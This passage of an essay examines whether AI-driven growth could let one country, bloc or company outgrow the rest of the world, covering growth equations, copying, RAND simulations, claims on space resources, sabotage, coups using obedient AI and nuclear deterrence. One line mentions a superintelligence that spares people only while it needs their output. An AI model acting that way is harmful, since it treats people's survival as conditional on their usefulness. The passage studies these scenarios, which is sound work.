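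In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) replies that labor's share of income falls to zero only under extreme assumptions. Either machines must replace people perfectly in every task, or capital must keep earning enough to attract new savings no matter how much of it already exists. Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet by making last year's machines obsolete. Suppose savers want a return of 4 percent and a robot earns 20 percent of its price each year. The robot is a good investment if it loses 10 percent of its value a year, but not if it loses 17 percent.

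Albrecht does find it plausible that capital's share will rise, and describes a path on which it reaches 60 or 70 percent and stops. Both sides agree that capital has not easily replaced labor in the past, as many studies show, but they disagree about how far AI will change that, and no data can settle the question yet.

### Why a larger economy might pull ahead

Shares stay constant in Christiano's economy because everyone who reinvests grows at the same rate. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers what would happen if larger economies grew faster. He thinks this could happen if capable robots were combined with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work people can do. A country could then use its output to build more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output to build still more.

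Davidson represents this with a hyperbolic equation:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*).

Here *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is the number of years, and *k* is a constant that is the same for every country. A country's growth rate at any moment is *k* times its current output, *Y*, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. If *k* is 0.0003, a country with a starting output of 100 initially grows at 3 percent a year, and one with a starting output of 50 grows at 1.5 percent.

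| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| 20 | 250 | 71 | 78% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 91 | 92% |
| 33 | 10,000 | 99 | 99% |

A few months later, the larger economy's output becomes infinite in the equation, so the equation can only describe a period before physical limits constrain growth.

Davidson also explains the widening gap in terms of time. If a country's output is 50 percent larger than its rival's and both grow by about 3 percent a year, it is about 14 years ahead, and it stays that far ahead if both follow the same path. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is enough for seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much as its rival.

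The arithmetic is sound but depends on the assumption that growth will accelerate. Rich economies have grown at a fairly steady rate for a long time, and Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed growth up much. By late 2026 AI wrote most of the leading laboratories' code and did a growing share of their research, so it was already helping to improve AI, but no large economy was close to doubling every two years.

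### Trade, self-sufficiency and precedent

Trade between the other countries makes them harder to outgrow, because if they trade freely with one another, they grow more like one large economy than like many small ones. If the United States produces 25 and all other countries together produce 75, with the same *k* as before, the other countries start out growing three times as fast. After 40 years, the American share has fallen below 5 percent. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

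He thinks the United States could reach that level by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 to 8 percent. American output is now about a third of the rest of the world's, and if that ratio rose eightfold, the United States would produce 73 percent of world output. The same calculation gives China 67 percent. The analogy is loose because Britain started from almost nothing, took four centuries, and never came close to half of world output.

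Davidson also points out that the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce slightly more than half of world output. That is true at market exchange rates, but the bloc would probably fall well short of half at purchasing-power parity, where the American share is much smaller. The bloc also consists of more than 30 governments, which would have to act together for years.

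No country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML, for example, builds machines that chipmakers elsewhere cannot easily replace. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts everyone's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. But this assumes that both sides lose the same share of output. A leader that depended on a few foreign suppliers might lose much more than its rivals.

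Members of a winning bloc might also worry that a majority within the bloc will later outgrow them. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer that no bloc forms. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop its own citizens from splitting off.

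### How fast others can copy

Davidson is fairly convinced by one objection, that followers can copy technology instead of inventing it. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades partly by adopting existing technology. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods.

Companies in the leading country would also have good reasons to spread its technology. An American AI system could direct workers in a German factory to build advanced robots, and both sides would profit. Those robots could then build the next generation in Germany. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) likewise predicts that commercial incentives will strongly affect how AI spreads. To prevent the technology from spreading, the American government would have to ban many profitable sales, which would make the country poorer at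 first but raise its share of future output.

Davidson therefore concludes that a country or bloc with more than half of world output could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether any country would make that effort, or how well it would work.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote about the conquistadors, thinks copying will matter much less. In the comments on a repost of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he argues that people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed. If AI made progress a hundred times faster in one country, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress, and a machine would be obsolete by the time foreign engineers had copied it.

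Davidson replied that other countries would have powerful AI too, so they could copy faster as well as invent faster. Davidson and Kokotajlo both accept that a six-month lead could be enormous while AI is rapidly improving its own software. Davidson expects that period to end and followers to have equally good AI soon afterwards. If building up factories and robots still took many years, the followers would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects the leader to have more than half of the useful industry by then.

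A simple model of copying in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) helps to explain the disagreement. Each month, a follower closes a fixed fraction of the gap in AI capability, in addition to doing its own research. Suppose the leader's research adds 1 point a month to the gap and copying closes 10 percent of it. The gap settles at 10 points, where the two effects cancel out. If the leader's research starts adding 100 points a month, the gap settles at 1,000 if copying is no faster, but stays at 10 if copying also becomes a hundred times faster.

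So far, followers have copied quickly. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has narrowed from 12 to 14 months to two or three, even though the United States tightened its controls on chip exports. It adds that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. This is good evidence against a lasting lead at the present pace of progress. It is weaker evidence if progress becomes much faster, since a three-month lead at a hundred times the normal pace would equal 25 years of normal progress.

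Countries also differ in how much they use AI models, whoever builds them. Anthropic (2025) found that Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected from its population, India 0.27 times and Nigeria 0.2 times. These figures cover one company's products in an early period, but they suggest that the gains from AI could go mainly to countries that are already rich.

### When an early lead lasts

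Technology that spreads may still leave the leader ahead if the lead helps to renew itself. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for RAND, models this with two blocs, a leader and a follower. In its simplest version, *x* is the gap in the quality of their AI and *z* is the gap in how widely they use it:

yearly change in *x* = *β* × *z* − *u* × *x*

yearly change in *z* = *ρ* × *x* − *v* × *z*.

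The gaps fade at the rates *u* and *v* as the follower catches up. But wider use gives the leader experience that improves its AI (*β*), and better AI leads to wider use (*ρ*). If both fading rates are positive, an early lead grows only when *β* × *ρ* is larger than *u* × *v*. For example, suppose both gaps fade by 20 percent a year, so that *u* × *v* is 0.04. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead disappears. If both are 0.3, the product is 0.09 and the lead grows by about 10 percent a year.

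The quality gap could also widen by itself, if better AI speeds up AI research more than copying can offset. Many researchers call this process an intelligence explosion. It makes *u* negative, and in this version of the model the lead then always grows. Fuller versions add a shortage of computer hardware, which initially slows the leader. But a richer leader can buy more hardware, use more AI and become richer still.

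Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. The lead faded in about 21 percent of them. In about 51 percent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the other 28 percent, the lead was the kind that grows, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer.

These percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for each value, so they are not probabilities. The quality gap could change by itself at any rate from −30 to +50 percent a year, with every rate equally likely, so it widened by itself in about five out of eight simulations. The upper limit combines an estimate of how fast AI software has been improving with guesses about how much automated research would speed up that improvement, how much of the progress would matter, and how much of the gain the leader could keep. Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a hundredfold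 gap, 96 percent had a quality gap that widened by itself. Nearly all the rest reached a hundredfold gap by reinvesting income in hardware.

Sytsma also tested a scenario in which the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and other supplies once the leader is five times as rich. Medium-strength restrictions prevented the hundredfold gap in 67.5 percent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6.2 percent of the cases with one. The model leaves out how a bloc with a fifth of its rival's income would enforce such restrictions. It also leaves out alliances, which defeated several earlier conquerors.

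### A company against everyone else

A company might keep its technology secret more easily than a country could, because it can refuse to sell. Davidson describes how a company might outgrow the world. It would first need to gain a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by being the first to automate AI research. It would then have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before a rival caught up.

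The company could not buy as much capital as everyone else holds, which Davidson puts at about $400 trillion, or four times a world output of $100 trillion. He supposes instead that it acquires $1 trillion of factories and robots that can build copies of themselves, and then has nine months before it loses its monopoly. If its capital doubles every month, it grows by a factor of 2⁹, or 512, to $512 trillion.

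| Time needed to double | Company's capital after nine months | Share of the world total, if others still hold $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 56% |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 5% |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 2% |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 0.4% |

The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. World output in 2026 is just over $128 trillion, so the same ratio of four would raise the rest of the world's output to about $512 trillion. The company would only match that, but one more month of doubling would put it far ahead.

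Davidson originally expected physical capital to double about once a year after AGI, and bet against the company. He later decided the race should start at the end of the intelligence explosion, when the company would have much better AI and more experience with robots. That made its success more plausible, but he still said in the comments that he would bet against it. In the most plausible version he could think of, the company had a lead of about six months, $250 billion of starting capital, and a doubling time that started at a month and kept getting shorter. To reach $400 trillion in those six months, its capital would have to double every 17 days on average.

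The company would also need cooperation from others. ASML could demand a large share of the profits from any new chipmaking machine, or wait six months and work with a rival. Foreign governments could tax factories on their territory. The company's own government would have strong security reasons to step in, since an industry that large could quickly produce weapons. The monthly doubling is also purely an assumption.

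### Claiming the solar system

Outgrowing others leaves them with what they already hold. Davidson's other argument concerns resources that nobody holds yet, especially the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. Claiming such resources is appropriation, but it isn't predation if nobody was using them.

Suppose a country produces 60 percent of the world's output of 100, and space resources add another 1,000. If countries claim those resources in proportion to their current output, the country gets 600 of the added 1,000 and still has 60 percent of the total. If the race is winner-take-all and the country wins, it gets all 1,000 and ends with about 96 percent. So claiming space resources raises the leader's share of world output only if it claims a larger share of them than its share of current output.

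Even dividing space resources in proportion to economic output could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose better technology lets a country produce 90 percent of world output with only 25 percent of the Earth's resources. The country's share of output should fall back toward 25 percent once technology reaches its limits and other countries catch up. But if it has by then claimed 90 percent of space resources, and these are a thousand times as large as the Earth's, it would keep about 90 percent of output.

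*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that countries with a temporary technological lead have often made it last by seizing land. It argues that one country or company could do the same by seizing resources in space, and come to dominate the others without making them poorer. The historical precedent shows little about how rivals would divide empty territory, because people already lived on most of the land those countries seized.

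Nobody knows whether the race would be winner-take-all. The case for it is strongest beyond the solar system, because a rival may be unable to overtake probes already travelling close to the speed of light. Within the solar system, other countries could see the leader's plans and launch their own rockets. Some people also doubt that the leader needs space. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* guesses that the Earth has enough room for growth to give one actor a decisive lead before anyone settles the solar system.

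A first mover might try to keep everyone else on the ground by filling Earth orbit with debris. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) estimates that debris now destroys about one in two million rockets that pass through. After a very severe chain reaction of collisions, it might destroy 22 percent, which would raise the cost of each successful launch by about 28 percent. Human-made objects in orbit today total about 15,000 tons. Blocking conventional rockets completely would take roughly a million tons of debris, even at the most damaging size and altitudes, and better shielding could still let rockets through.

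These are rough estimates, but they make debris an unlikely way to close off space. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* acknowledges that other methods might work better, since armies already study how to stop missiles shortly after launch. A country that shot down its rivals' rockets would be using force to keep them out of a place they have a right to enter. Project Ploughshares' *Freedom in outer space at risk* explains that no country may claim or control outer space, which is shared as a commons. A country with most of the world's industry could probably ignore that rule unless the others were willing to fight to enforce it.

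### Where force could enter

Davidson deliberately leaves out war and presents outgrowing as a way to become dominant without aggression. But a leader would be tempted to use force or fraud at several points. Refusing to sell its own technology takes nothing from anyone. If the leader blockaded its rivals, or threatened other countries until they stopped trading with those rivals, it would be coercing them even if it took nothing from them.

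Sabotage could matter more. Davidson lists cyberattacks on competitors among the ways a company might protect its monopoly. In the comments, Kokotajlo argues that a leader with a six-month advantage would look for ways to slow its rivals down, and that superintelligent advisers would probably find some. In one of his examples, a company persuades the government to merge all AI projects in the name of beating China and ends up controlling its competitors' computers. He also suggests that a company could steal ASML's data or bribe its employees if ASML refused to cooperate.

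Davidson doubts that hacking would work, because such firms keep important data offline and in their employees' heads. But he calls sabotage the strongest part of Kokotajlo's case, since it could lengthen a lead from months to years. A saboteur could also increase its share without keeping anything, like the taker that destroys all its loot in the share equations.

A coup could provide the coordination that a democracy lacks. Davidson suggests that a small group might seize a leading country and use obedient AI systems to run its government and much of its economy. The group could then ban the sales that spread technology, even if companies and voters objected. It would resemble Cortés and Pizarro in taking over a working state but would have far fewer allies to reward. It would gain the country by appropriation and, if it got that far, would gain the rest of the world's output mostly by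 outgrowing other countries.

A leader with self-replicating robots would also have less reason to spare its victims. Thompson's superintelligence spares people only while it needs what they will produce.

Nuclear weapons may limit how far any leader can use force. In an exchange that Davidson posted under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, pointed out that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. He and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, made the same case in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. They accept that AI could help find hidden weapons but think physics and countermeasures would limit how much it could help.

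Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large enough lead in AI could let one country disarm another before the other could strike back. Davidson made a similar argument in reply to Winter-Levy. The evidence so far favors Winter-Levy, since no country has disarmed a nuclear rival by force, but no country has had a technological lead as large as the one Davidson and Pimpale have in mind.

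Deterrence protects a country against conquest much better than against being outgrown. The Soviet Union's thousands of nuclear weapons did not stop its share of world output from shrinking. A nuclear power that expected to fall behind forever might act differently, for example by threatening war if the leading country tried to claim most of the solar system.
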